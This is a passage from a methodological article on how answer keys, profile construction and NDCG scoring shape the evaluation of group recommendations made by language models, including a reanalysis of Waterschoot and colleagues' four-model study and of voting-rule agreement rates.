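| 200 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| 400 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.74 |

With 400 ratings, listing them by user lowered accuracy from 0.40 to 0.16, probably because the model had to find an item's rating in eight separate lists before combining them. The rule and the preferences were the same, so a low score in a test like this can reflect the prompt's layout as much as difficulty with the rule.

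Phi4 looks much better on NDCG@10 than on accuracy, but it is hard to say how good its 0.74 is because Waterschoot and colleagues don't explain how they set the gains. If the gains are sums of ratings, ten items drawn at random from fifty would score about 0.74 on average in a group of eight. If the gains are each item's highest rating, as they could be for MPL, random lists would average about 0.92. Mistral's NDCG@10 of 0.67 on the same profiles could therefore be well above chance or below it.

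Newer models have long since surpassed all four. The models in Du's 2026 experiment applied the rules named in the prompt perfectly, although the experiment's profiles had only ten ratings each, a size that Phi4 could already handle. The older results are still useful for designing tests because they show that profile size, layout and examples can all affect the score, so researchers need to report all three.

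### Scoring against a rule nobody mentioned

Suppose the prompt only asks for a recommendation, and the model answers "item 4" for the profile at the start of this section. The model may have added the ratings incorrectly, or it may have chosen the item because one user rated it 10. Top-one accuracy against an ADD key counts both as errors.

Some studies, such as Antonela Tommasel's *Fairness Matters* (2024), have compared models with a rule the models were not asked to use. Waterschoot and colleagues say the study tested film recommendations by three language models, with and without sensitive information about the users in the prompt, and used additive aggregation as the baseline. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *LLMs Impact Group Recommendation Fairness*, the study found patterns in how the sensitive attributes affected the recommendations.

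For that question, the most informative comparison is between a model's recommendations with and without the sensitive information, which doesn't require an answer key. The additive baseline measures how close the recommendations are to ADD. It can't show by itself that a model treated a group unfairly, because a model that gave more weight to the least satisfied member would also move away from ADD. Waterschoot and colleagues noted that earlier studies hadn't told models to apply the rules used for comparison. They responded in May by naming the rule, and in July 2025 they took recommendations made without a named rule and compared them to four rules at once.

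### Groups assembled from strangers

Records of what real groups wanted are scarce, and this was a problem for researchers well before language models. Ceh-Varela, Cao and Lauw (2022), in *Performance Evaluation of Aggregation-based Group Recommender Systems for Ephemeral Groups*, reviewed 175 studies and knew of no public dataset with both the members' individual preferences and the true group preference for groups that form only once. Researchers usually make up groups instead, using a few people from a dataset of individual ratings, such as MovieLens for films. These people have never met, so nobody knows what they would have chosen together.

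The recommender combines the members' predicted ratings to choose something for the group, and the researcher then has to combine their actual ratings to decide for them whether the choice was good. Najjar and Wilson called the researcher's task "a complementary aggregation problem" in *Evaluating Group Recommendation Strategies in Memory-Based Collaborative Filtering*.

Najjar and Wilson tried to avoid the second problem by testing only films that every member of a group had rated the same. If three people all gave a film 4 stars, the average, the lowest and the highest rating are all 4, so it doesn't matter which one goes in the key.

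Najjar's (2015) doctoral dissertation at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, *Group modeling, recommendation and evaluation in collaborative filtering group-based recommender systems*, reports this test on 60,000 group-film pairs. The groups had two to five members with high, medium or low similarity. For each pair, Najjar hid the members' ratings of the film, predicted them from the ratings of people with similar tastes, and combined the predictions by taking the average, the lowest or the highest.

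Averaging came closest to the true rating in groups with low similarity, and in most groups with medium similarity. In highly similar groups of four or five, the highest prediction came closest. But we can learn little from this about how groups should combine conflicting tastes, since the members agreed on the films tested. Their predicted ratings differed only because the predictions were wrong. Averaging helps because some of the errors cancel out, and if the highest prediction was the most accurate, the predictions were probably generally too low. The test avoids an arbitrary key by leaving out the cases where a group needs an aggregation rule.

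Najjar's next experiment put those cases back. The films no longer had to have identical ratings, and Najjar scored each of the three ways of combining predictions against three keys: the average, lowest and highest of the members' actual ratings. Item A in Masthoff's table shows what to expect. Suppose a recommender predicts all three ratings perfectly, as 10, 1 and 10. Its error still depends on the key:

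| Predictions combined by | Error if the key is the average (7) | Error if the key is the lowest (1) | Error if the key is the highest (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Lowest | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Highest | 3 | 9 | 0 |

Najjar's predictions weren't perfect, but each key still favoured the rule that had produced it, for every group size and every level of similarity. Of 324 statistical comparisons between results under different keys, only 4 showed no significant difference.

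Najjar had predicted this, and it follows almost entirely from arithmetic. The more informative result is that the choice of key mattered most for the groups whose members disagreed most. Among pairs with very similar tastes, the accuracy of averaging under the average key correlated at 0.72 with its accuracy under the lowest-rating key. Among groups of five with dissimilar tastes, the correlation was only 0.10.

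According to Najjar, most earlier studies with synthetic groups built averaging into the evaluation. Some averaged the members' ratings to make the answer key, while others scored the recommendation for each member and averaged the scores. Najjar found little evidence that real groups decide almost entirely by averaging. When a study finds that averaging works best, as Ceh-Varela and colleagues did when they compared ten ways of aggregating preferences, readers need to know whether the evaluation also used averaging before they treat the result as support for it.

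### Actual ratings or predicted ones

A researcher who scores a list separately for each member doesn't need a group key at first, but still needs to know what each member likes. Datasets contain only a small fraction of the ratings people could give. *Coupled or Decoupled Evaluation for Group Recommendation Methods?*, a 2021 workshop paper by Peska and Malecek, compared two ways of dealing with the missing ratings.

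- Coupled evaluation hides some of the members' actual ratings and checks the group's recommendations against them. A recommended item that a member never rated earns nothing for that member.
- Decoupled evaluation treats the recommender's predicted ratings as the truth. Every member then has a score for every item, and the test measures only how well a method combines those scores.

They tested eight methods on film and music data, with up to 1,000 synthetic groups for each combination of group size and type. They scored each method's list of twenty items for every group member, using NDCG and average relevance. The table gives NDCG results for three of the methods, for groups of eight people with similar tastes in films. AVG is averaging, which is equivalent to ADD. GFAR is designed to give every member at least one item they will like, and EP-FuzzDA is designed to share satisfaction proportionally.

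| Method | Coupled, average member | Decoupled, average member | Decoupled, worst-off member |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVG | 0.175 (6th of 8) | 0.569 (1st) | 0.402 (3rd) |
| GFAR | 0.203 (1st) | 0.497 (6th) | 0.304 (7th) |
| EP-FuzzDA | 0.157 (7th) | 0.556 (2nd) | 0.459 (1st) |

GFAR and AVG swap places between the first two columns. Across all eight methods, the correlation between coupled and decoupled results was −0.29 for NDCG and −0.32 for average relevance, so methods that did better in one evaluation tended to do slightly worse in the other. For groups with divergent tastes, the correlation was usually positive, but the best method still differed between the two evaluations.

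Peska and Malecek suspect that both evaluations are biased. People are more likely to have rated popular films, and recommenders tend to put popular films at the top of each person's list. Coupled evaluation therefore favours methods that pick individual members' top items, since those are the most likely to have a hidden rating. Decoupled evaluation may have the opposite bias. The recommender Peska and Malecek used rarely predicted that anyone would dislike an item, so items that everybody likes seem easy to find, which helps methods that look for agreement.

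To test the first explanation, the researchers repeated the coupled evaluation while giving less and less weight to popular items. The ranking of the methods moved towards the decoupled ranking for similar groups, as they had expected, but often didn't for divergent groups. Even with the strongest correction, the coupled and decoupled rankings on the film data were closer to opposite than to identical.

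Tests that give a language model a complete table of ratings don't have this problem, because the ratings in the prompt are stipulated to be the members' preferences and none have to be predicted. They still have the problem shown in the last two columns of the table. Both columns use the same predicted ratings and the same lists, but averaging the members' scores puts AVG first, while looking only at the worst-off member puts EP-FuzzDA first. Peska and Malecek didn't have to choose a winning item for each group, but they did have to combine eight people's scores into one.

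## How disagreement between rules changes a model's score

Changing the answer key from one rule to another can change a model's score only on profiles where the two rules pick different options. Suppose a researcher measures top-one accuracy against rule A and again against rule B, and neither rule ever produces a tie. Four numbers determine both scores:

- q is the share of profiles that are agreement cases, where A and B pick the same option.
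- p is the share of agreement cases in which the model picks that option.
- a is the share of conflict cases in which the model picks A's winner.
- b is the share of conflict cases in which the model picks B's winner.

The model can also pick a third option in a conflict case, so a and b may add up to less than 1. The scores are:

Score on A's key = qp + (1 − q)a

Score on B's key = qp + (1 − q)b

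If two rules agree on a fraction q of profiles, the model's scores under them can differ only because of the remaining 1 − q. The difference is (1 − q)(a − b), where a and b are the fractions of those remaining profiles on which the model matches the first and second rule. It can't be larger than 1 − q, and it is zero if the model matches each rule equally often, even if the rules disagree on most profiles.

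In the following invented example, the rules agree on 80% of profiles (q = 0.8), and both models get all of those profiles right (p = 1).

| Model | a | b | Score on A's key | Score on B's key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Model 2 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Model 1 leads by 0.10 on A's key and trails by 0.10 on B's. Neither model made an arithmetic error, since every answer won under at least one of the rules. But someone who saw only the scores on A's key would think Model 2 made eleven times as many mistakes as Model 1.

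A higher q makes the leads smaller, but which model leads still depends on the key. With q = 0.98, Model 1 would still lead on A's key, by 0.999 to 0.989, and Model 2 on B's, by 0.991 to 0.981. Model 1 can lead on both keys only if it does sufficiently better than Model 2 on the cases where the rules agree. At q = 0.8, Model 2 would have to get more than one in eight of those cases wrong.

A model that makes mistakes can also outscore one that applies its rule perfectly. Suppose one model follows rule A but errs on 15% of profiles, while another follows rule B without error. On A's key, the first model scores 0.85. The second is right only where the two rules agree, so it scores q, or 0.80. In general, an imperfect follower of A outscores a perfect follower of B on A's key whenever its accuracy is higher than q. On B's key, the second model scores 1 and the first scores between 0.68 and 0.71,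 depending on how many of its errors match B's winner.

The careless model's lead on A's key is justified only if the prompt named rule A. A score of 0.85 doesn't by itself show that a model was careless, because a model that got every agreement case right and picked A's winner in a quarter of the conflict cases would score the same.

### How often voting rules agree

Voting theorists have long studied how often rules agree, though mostly for rules that use rankings. Wilson and Pritchard (2012), in *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis*, calculated exact agreement rates for three options and a very large number of voters. Their model treats every division of the voters among the six possible rankings as equally likely.

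| Rules | Same winner | Same full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality and Borda | 82.4% | 56.5% |
| Antiplurality and Borda | 68.7% | 56.5% |
| Plurality and antiplurality | 52.3% | 29.6% |

Antiplurality picks the option that the fewest people rank last. Like LMS, it depends only on the bottom of people's preferences, and it often disagrees with plurality, which depends only on the top. All the common rules pick the same winner 51.3% of the time. Full rankings match less often than winners, so in a test that scores top-ten lists, two rules will produce the same answer key for few profiles. A measure such as NDCG@10 reduces the effect of these mismatches on the score by giving partial credit.

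Rules agree much more often in real elections. In *Comparative Analysis of Counting Methods Using Documented Ranked Preference Elections*, Calia, Conigliari and colleagues (2023) applied five methods to the ballots from 521 single-winner elections: plurality, Borda, Condorcet, instant runoff (the single transferable vote with one winner) and Baldwin's method, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the lowest Borda score. All five picked the same winner in 85.4% of the elections. Plurality and Borda agreed in 89.4% of the elections. Condorcet and instant runoff agreed in 98.4% of the elections that had a Condorcet winner.

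The rate of agreement varied with the kind of election. All the methods agreed in 88.1% of the 452 political elections, which implies a rate of only about 68% for the other 69 elections, mostly held by trade unions. They agreed in 93.5% of 77 separate votes for baseball awards. Calia and colleagues suspect that the political elections included more one-sided contests, and that baseball writers move towards a consensus because their votes are published.

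The rules conflicted most often in close elections. In the 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont, Kurt Wright had the most first-place votes, Bob Kiss won the instant runoff, and Andy Montroll had the highest Borda score and would have beaten either of them in a two-way race.

These rates of agreement are probably too high for the tests that researchers give language models. In the political ballots that Calia and colleagues examined, an average of 41.8% of voters ranked only one candidate. If every voter did that, all five methods would pick the candidate with the most votes. A language model usually receives every member's rating of every option, so the rules can disagree more often.

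Boehmer and Schaar (2022), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, used complete rankings, most of which came from sources other than human voters, such as a week's tennis rankings, a stage of the Tour de France or a ranking of cities by one measure of quality of life. In samples with 30 votes and 15 options, agreement between pairs of rules ranged from 74% for plurality and Borda to 96% for two similar runoff methods.

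Most of that agreement came from the 86% of samples that had a Condorcet winner, which all the rules usually picked. In the other samples, agreement fell by 27 to 48 percentage points for every pair of rules except the two runoff methods. Only 37% of the samples from the city rankings had a Condorcet winner, and the rules agreed least often there. So a value of q measured on one collection of preferences may be badly wrong for another, even with the same two rules.

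### Group size, number of options and polarisation

Small groups are less likely to have a Condorcet winner. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) found one in 73.6% of 22,309 online polls but in all except two of 538 American elections, which had far more voters. Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion* reports that, among non-political polls from the same online service, 83% of those with at least 10 votes had a Condorcet winner, compared with 98.8% of those with at least 300.

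This is partly because small groups often split evenly. Two people have a Condorcet winner only if they share a favourite, which happens one time in five when each ranks five options at random.

These studies don't cover ADD, LMS or MPL, but we can calculate how often those rules agree when ratings are random. Suppose two people rate two options independently and uniformly at random, on a scale fine enough that no two ratings are equal. The option with the lowest of the four ratings is equally likely to have the second-lowest, second-highest or highest as its other rating.

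One option has the lowest of the four ratings. If its other rating is the second-lowest or second-highest, the other option has the higher minimum, maximum and sum, so LMS, MPL and ADD all pick that other option. If its other rating is the highest, MPL picks the option with the two extreme ratings, LMS picks the other one, and ADD picks each half the time. LMS and MPL therefore agree on two-thirds of profiles, and ADD agrees with each of them on five-sixths.

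A similar calculation for longer lists gives these rates for two people:

| Options | ADD and LMS agree | ADD and MPL agree | LMS and MPL agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 83% | 67% |
| 5 | 79% | 57% | 41% |
| 10 | 79% | 40% | 28% |

Adding options hardly affects agreement between ADD and LMS. An option needs two high ratings to have the highest minimum in a long list, so it usually has a high sum too. MPL agrees less with both as the list grows, because a long list nearly always contains an option that one person loves, and the other person may hate it.

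With random ratings, the rules conflict more in larger groups. For five options, LMS and MPL agree on 41% of profiles with two people, 28% with four and 24% with eight. The correlation between an option's lowest rating and the sum of its ratings also falls, from 0.87 for two people to 0.71 for four and 0.55 for eight. The online polls show the opposite pattern. A larger electorate makes a tie between two options less likely, which helps a Condorcet winner emerge. But one person's rating can change the LMS choice, and a larger group is more likely to include somebody who dislikes what everyone else wants.

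Opposed tastes make the result even more sensitive to the rule. If two people rate options from 0 to 10 and one person's rating is always 10 minus the other's, every option's ratings sum to 10, so ADD ranks them all equally. LMS picks an option that both people rate near the middle of the scale, and MPL picks one that one person loves and the other hates. If one person then raises a single rating by a point, ADD picks that option, however high or low each person rates it.

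Najjar's comparison of keys for film groups, described earlier, used actual preferences and found that the choice of key mattered most when members had dissimilar tastes. Similarly, in simulations by Merrill, summarised in Accurate Democracy's *Different uses for voting*, instant runoff picked the Condorcet winner less often when society was polarised. Instant runoff and other rules that don't guarantee picking that winner also picked it less often as the number of candidates grew.

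### How the choice of profiles sets q

A researcher who creates the profiles also determines q, sometimes deliberately. Du generated random ratings for two users and five options until there were 600 profiles where ADD and LMS conflict and 400 where they agree. This makes q exactly 0.4, compared with about 0.79 for random ratings without these quotas, ignoring ties. Du used the same quotas for pairs of real MovieLens users, so the final set doesn't show how often ADD and LMS disagree for such pairs.

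The effect on a score can be large. Take a model that always picks ADD's winner, and score it against an LMS key:

| Source of the profiles | q | Score on the LMS key |
|---|---|---|
| Du's quotas | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Unsorted random ratings, two people and five options | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Two people with identical ratings | 1 | 1 |

The model behaves the same way each time. Du's quotas were sensible for studying conflict, because 600 conflict cases are enough to estimate a model's preference for one rule over the other to within a few percentage points. But they would be a poor basis for estimating how often a model satisfies an LMS key in everyday use.

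Independent random ratings avoid this kind of sorting, but they assume that people's tastes are unrelated, and in real groups they often are related. Friends may both like a film because it is good, or because shared tastes helped make them friends, and this would raise q. A family in which the parents always want one kind of film and the children another could have a lower q than random ratings suggest. *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections* (2023) distinguishes agreement from polarization. Random rankings are at the opposite end of a diversity scale from unanimity, but they don't resemble an electorate divided into two opposed camps.

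For large electorates, random preferences clearly produce too much conflict. Calia and colleagues point out that if every ranking is equally likely, all the candidates finish close to a tie, and methods disagree most in close elections. Their simulated random ballots produced more disagreement than real ballots did. Random preferences also produce too many majority cycles. In Wilson and Pritchard's model, one in sixteen elections with three options has no Condorcet winner, which would be about 16 in 253. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* examined 253 electoral polls from 59 countries and found no robust evidence of a cycle in any of them. It is less clear whether random ratings overstate or understate conflict in a household of four, because national elections are weak evidence of how closely a family's tastes match.

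Sorting random groups by similarity doesn't produce groups like friends with nearly identical tastes or a family with opposite ones. In a July 2025 study, Waterschoot and colleagues generated 1,500 groups of four with random ratings from 0 to 100. They measured the average distance between members' ratings and labelled 242 groups uniform and 236 divergent, using cut-offs one standard deviation below and above the mean. But one standard deviation of that distance is only about 6% of the mean with 25 items, and less than 4% with 75. The "uniform" groups were therefore only slightly more alike than the "divergent" ones.

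Researchers who build groups from real users also have to choose how large and how similar to make them. *A Detailed Performance Evaluation of Aggregation-based Group Recommender Systems* (Ceh-Varela, Cao and Lauw, 2021) reviewed 179 studies and found no standard for either. Some studies grouped people at random, while others looked for similar or dissimilar members, and their conclusions sometimes contradicted each other. For example, some found that recommenders worked better for small groups, while others found that they worked worse.

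A researcher can partly correct for an unrealistic q by estimating p, a and b from the test and combining them with a value of q measured on the groups of interest. Suppose a model gets every agreement case right and picks LMS's winner in 30% of conflict cases. Against an LMS key, it would score 0.58 with Du's quotas and 0.93 for groups in which the rules agree 90% of the time. The second figure assumes the model would behave the same way in both sets of conflict cases. Du's results give some reason to doubt this, since the models' choices differed between the random profiles and the MovieLens ones.

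### When conflicts are rare

If q is close to 1, the choice of key has little effect on a model's average score. With q = 0.98, changing the key can't move any model's score by more than 0.02, so a difference of 0.10 between two models would have to come mostly from cases where the rules agree. A researcher who wants to know whether a model usually gives a group a sensible recommendation could reasonably use either rule.

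When two rules rarely disagree, the average score shows almost nothing about what a model does when people's interests conflict. A model that always picks ADD's winner would score 0.98 on an LMS key, even though it never picks LMS's winner when the two rules disagree. In a test with 1,000 profiles, the rules would pick different winners in only 20. If a model chose ADD's winner in about half of those, the estimate of that rate would have a standard error of 11 percentage points, too large to reliably distinguish the model from one that chose ADD's winner 60% of the time.

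The few cases where ADD and LMS have different winners still matter to the group's members. In every such case, at least one member rates ADD's winner lower than anyone rates LMS's winner, but LMS's winner has a lower total rating.

The conflicts may also be concentrated in a few groups. If the rules always agree for 95% of groups and agree only 60% of the time for the other 5%, the overall q is still 0.98. For that 5%, a model's score could differ by up to 0.4 depending on the key.

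## Four models scored against four rules

In *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, Waterschoot and colleagues asked four language models for group recommendations without naming an aggregation rule, then scored the same lists against four rules. They concluded that scoring against one rule, as earlier studies had done with ADD, "might create an incorrect picture" of what different models can do.

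They generated 1,500 groups of four people, with 500 groups for each list length of 25, 50 or 75 items. Each person gave every item a random rating from 0 to 100, a scale they chose because it produces fewer ties than a ten-point one. The users and items had only labels such as "Item_7", so the models couldn't draw on knowledge of films or restaurants. In the prompt, they described the model as an expert in group recommendations, explained the rating scale, and asked for a top ten and an explanation.

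The models were Llama 3.1, Mistral NeMo, Gemma 3 and Phi4, with 8 to 14 billion parameters. For each group, a script computed the top ten items under ADD, MPL, LMS and APP. Waterschoot and colleagues used NDCG@10 to compare each model's list with each of the script's four lists. They also scored a list of ten items drawn at random.

| Items | List from | ADD | MPL | LMS | APP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
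| 25 | Llama | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 25 | Mistral | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 25 | Gemma | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 25 | Phi4 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 25 | Random | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 50 | Llama | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| 50 | Mistral | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 50 | Gemma | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 50 | Phi4 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| 50 | Random | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
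| 75 | Llama | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 75 | Mistral | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 75 | Gemma | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 75 | Phi4 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 75 | Random | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

With 25 items, the ranking of the models depends heavily on which rule is used to score them. Llama leads on ADD, Gemma leads on MPL and APP, and Llama and Mistral tie for the lead on LMS. Mistral comes last on ADD, MPL and APP, and Gemma comes last on LMS.

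Gemma beats Llama by 0.07 under MPL and loses to it by 0.05 under LMS. Someone who scored the models only against ADD would miss these differences and conclude that Llama, Gemma and Phi4 behave much alike, because their ADD scores are within 0.01 of each other.

With 75 items, Phi4 leads under all four rules, so any one of them is enough to identify the top model. The ranking of the other models still depends on the rule, since Gemma is second under MPL and last under the other three.

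Waterschoot and colleagues don't give confidence intervals, so it is hard to tell which of the small gaps are real. If the scores of individual lists have a standard deviation of about 0.2, an average over 500 groups has a standard error of about 0.01. Llama's lead of 0.01 on ADD with 25 items could then easily be due to chance, but the reversal between Llama and Gemma is much too large for chance to explain.

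### Correcting for chance

All the models' scores fall as the number of items grows. Waterschoot and colleagues attribute this to the task's greater complexity and the larger number of options. But the random lists' scores also fall, from about 0.67 to 0.41, and the complexity of the task can't affect a random list. Its score falls because ten items drawn from 75 are less likely to match the key than ten drawn from 25.

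To allow for this, one can rescale the scores so that a random list gets 0 and a perfect list gets 1:

corrected score = (score − random score) / (1 − random score)

*AssayBench* (De Brouwer, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) used this formula in a test where models predict which genes matter most in a laboratory experiment. Some experiments' results are easier to guess than others, so the uncorrected scores weren't comparable across experiments.

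Phi4's score on ADD shows the effect. With 25 items, the corrected score is (0.91 − 0.67) / (1 − 0.67), or 0.73. With 75 items, it is (0.81 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41), or 0.68. The original score fell by 0.10, while the corrected score fell by only 0.05. Each cell below gives the corrected scores for 25, 50 and 75 items, in that order.

| Model | ADD | MPL | LMS | APP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.76, 0.60, 0.61 | 0.65, 0.44, 0.47 | 0.45, 0.42, 0.42 | 0.58, 0.48, 0.48 |
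| Mistral | 0.67, 0.54, 0.56 | 0.59, 0.44, 0.41 | 0.45, 0.42, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.46, 0.48 |
| Gemma | 0.73, 0.63, 0.53 | 0.85, 0.67, 0.52 | 0.30, 0.29, 0.26 | 0.64, 0.52, 0.40 |
| Phi4 | 0.73, 0.67, 0.68 | 0.74, 0.60, 0.62 | 0.36, 0.40, 0.46 | 0.58, 0.56, 0.53 |

Most scores still fall when the number of items rises from 25 to 50, but from 50 to 75 only Gemma clearly gets worse. The other three models' corrected scores drop by at most about 0.03, and several rise slightly. Phi4's corrected score for matching LMS improves with every increase in the number of items, although its uncorrected score falls from 0.79 to 0.69. Rounding in the published figures can move a corrected score by about 0.02, so the smallest changes are not meaningful.

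The correction also makes the differences between rules easier to see. With 25 items, Gemma scores 0.95 on MPL and 0.77 on LMS before the correction, and 0.85 and 0.30 after it.

The correction can't change which model leads under a given rule and list length, because every model's score there goes through the same formula. It can change conclusions in other settings. Karmaker and Feng (2022), in *Joint Upper & Lower Bound Normalization for IR Evaluation*, tested similar corrections on eight methods of ranking search results, where the random score varies from one search to the next. They took the 1,000 searches on which the methods barely beat a random order and compared pairs of methods 140 times. One version of the correction changed whether the difference was significant in 46 of those comparisons, but in none when they used all 10,000 searches.

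### What the score measures

As in their May 2025 study, Waterschoot and colleagues don't state how they set the gains for NDCG. *Quality Metrics in Recommender Systems* (2022) found that some libraries give every relevant item the same gain, while others base the gain on the item's rating. One library returned 0.463 where others returned 0.093, because a bug had left out the normalisation.

An item's gain can't have been its score under the rule, such as its sum for ADD or its lowest rating for LMS. If it had been, random lists would have scored about 0.75 on ADD, 0.84 on MPL and 0.5 on LMS with 25 items. They actually scored 0.67, 0.66 and 0.67.

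The simplest alternative gives a gain of 1 to the ten items in the key and 0 to all the others. Karmaker and Feng show how to calculate the expected score of a random list. Every position has the same expected gain, which is the average gain of all the items, or 10/n if ten of n items are relevant. A perfect list has a gain of 1 in each of the top ten positions, so the expected NDCG@10 of a random list is also 10/n. This gives 0.40, 0.20 and 0.13 for the three list lengths, far below the published 0.67, 0.52 and 0.41.

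A variant of this method comes much closer to the published figures. It uses the same gains of 1 and 0 but divides by the score of the best possible ordering of the ten items the model returned, instead of the score of a perfect list. Random lists would then average 0.70, 0.52 and 0.41. The last two match the published figures and the first is slightly too high, so this reconstruction is plausible but not certain. A program could easily work this way by accident if its NDCG function receives only the gains of the returned items and not those of the relevant items the model missed.

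This would matter a great deal, as two invented lists show:

| List | Usual NDCG@10 | Dividing by the best order of the returned items |
|---|---|---|
| One item from the key, in first place | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Nine items from the key, in places two to ten | 0.78 | 0.83 |

With the second method, a list that shares one item with the key can outscore a list that shares nine. If Waterschoot and colleagues used it, their scores reflect how early each list puts the items it shares with the key much more than how many it shares. A model could then score well against several rules while missing most of the items in each rule's top ten. Even with the chance correction, which sets random lists to 0, a score of 1 would no longer mean that the list matched the key.

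Ties are a further problem, especially for APP. In a group of four, an item can have only zero to four approvals. Waterschoot and colleagues don't give the threshold, but if it was 50, a group with 75 items would have about five items with four approvals and about nineteen with three. To fill a top ten, the script would have to choose about five of those nineteen in some other way, and a model that chose a different five would lose points for no good reason. MPL also produces ties, despite the 0-to-100 scale. If the ratings are whole numbers, two or more items tie for first place in over four-fifths of the 75-item groups.

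### Which rule the lists resemble

Waterschoot and colleagues concluded that Gemma's lists were most like MPL's and the other three models' lists were most like ADD's. This fits the table, except that Phi4 scores 0.91 on both rules with 25 items and Gemma scores 0.72 on both with 75.

A model's list may resemble ADD's without matching it because the model combines the ratings in some other way, or because it adds them and makes mistakes. An earlier study by Waterschoot and colleagues gives an idea of how many mistakes to expect. When they told Phi4 which rule to apply to four people's ratings of 50 items, its NDCG@10 was 0.83. In their later study, which used the same number of people and items but named no rule, Phi4 scored 0.84 against ADD.

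The comparison is rough, because the earlier figure covers four rules and is based on ratings from 0 to 10. Still, Phi4 fell about as far short of a perfect score when it was told the rule as when it wasn't, so its 0.84 is poor evidence that it was using anything other than ADD. This is less of a problem with larger and newer models, such as those Du tested in 2026, because they can apply a named rule to a small table without error.

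The MPL and LMS scores are more revealing, because we can work out roughly how a perfect ADD list would compare with each of those keys. With random ratings from four people, the top tens overlap as follows:

| Items | Items shared by the ADD and LMS top tens | Items shared by the ADD and MPL top tens |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | about 7 | about 6.5 |
| 50 | about 6.5 | about 4.5 |
| 75 | about 6.5 | about 3.5 |

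As the list grows, ADD stays close to LMS but moves away from MPL, as it does with single winners. A model that followed ADD perfectly should therefore match LMS better than MPL with 75 items.

All four models scored higher on MPL than on LMS. With 75 items, Phi4 scored 0.78 on MPL and 0.69 on LMS, and Gemma scored 0.72 and 0.58. The gaps for Llama and Mistral were only 0.02 and 0.01, but a perfect ADD list would have scored clearly higher on LMS. Random addition errors would lower a list's match with both keys, and wouldn't normally put MPL ahead.

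The models seem to have given very high individual ratings more weight than ADD does, and low ratings less. They may have scanned the table for large numbers instead of adding up every item's ratings. The prompt may have encouraged this by describing the table as information about items the users "like". Scoring against an ADD key alone would have shown that the lists were imperfect but not revealed this pattern.

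Waterschoot and colleagues also argue from their results that if a model's list doesn't match one rule but does match another, it may still be the right output for a particular group. That is true if the group has a reason to accept the second rule. Gemma's score of 0.95 on MPL is not such a reason. It means that Gemma picked items that somebody loved, and in a group of four with random ratings, somebody else will often have hated them.

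### Similar and dissimilar groups

Waterschoot and colleagues also checked whether the models did better when a group's members had similar tastes. For each of the 48 combinations of model, rule and list length, they subtracted the average score for divergent groups from the average score for uniform ones.

With 25 items, the models scored slightly higher on uniform groups under every rule. The results for longer lists were mixed. Twelve of the 48 differences were larger than 0.05, and five of those were Gemma's. Waterschoot and colleagues single out Gemma's score on LMS with 75 items, which was 0.11 higher for uniform groups. This would make sense if Gemma favours items with one very high rating, because such items are more likely to also have a very low rating when tastes differ.

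They concluded that group structure had little effect, but the test was very unlikely to find a large one, because members of "uniform" groups were only slightly more alike than members of "divergent" ones. Each comparison also used few groups, about 80 of each kind if the labelled groups were spread evenly over the three list lengths. With a standard deviation of 0.2 for individual lists, the difference between the averages for the two kinds has a standard error of about 0.03, so some of the twelve larger differences are probably due to chance.

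A better test would use groups built from the start with members who are alike or opposed. *Consensus vs. Dissent* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile, 2026), a later study of restaurant recommendations, used such groups, as well as groups with two camps and groups with a single dissenter.

### What the explanations claimed

The prompt asked each model to explain its procedure, with an example, to someone who knew nothing about recommender systems. The models gave about 6,000 explanations. Waterschoot and colleagues sorted them with a program that looked for key phrases, allowed for small differences in wording and could give one explanation several labels. They labelled 100 explanations by hand to check the program. The two sets of labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, which is usually considered substantial agreement. Kappa corrects for chance with the same formula used above, so the program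 achieved about three-quarters of the possible improvement over random labelling.

The table shows the percentage of explanations with each label, for 25, 50 and 75 items. "Undefined popularity" covers explanations that described the items as popular or well liked with no account of how the model had worked this out.

| Model | Averaging | Similarity | Diversity | Undefined popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
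| Llama | 21, 41, 74 | 26, 43, 75 | 15, 13, 6 | 76, 56, 23 |
| Mistral | 67, 86, 78 | 1, 5, 1 | 11, 36, 64 | 25, 10, 22 |
| Gemma | 74, 84, 79 | 5, 1, 1 | 27, 23, 26 | 24, 16, 18 |
| Phi4 | 97, 99, 94 | 0, 0, 1 | 28, 30, 46 | 2, 1, 6 |

Averaging was the most commonly claimed method overall, and it appeared in almost all of Phi4's explanations. Llama's explanations changed the most as the lists grew. With 25 items, most cited popularity without defining it. With 75, about three-quarters mentioned averaging and about three-quarters mentioned similarity between users or items. Claims that the list had been made diverse became more common in Mistral's and Phi4's explanations. The explanations barely differed between uniform and divergent groups, and no label's share changed by as much as four percentage points for any model.

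Averaging and adding ratings give the same order when everyone has rated every item, so the claims of averaging seem to fit the high ADD scores. But the two orders can differ when ratings are missing. For example, an item with one rating of 90 has a higher average than an item that four people rated 80, but a much lower sum.

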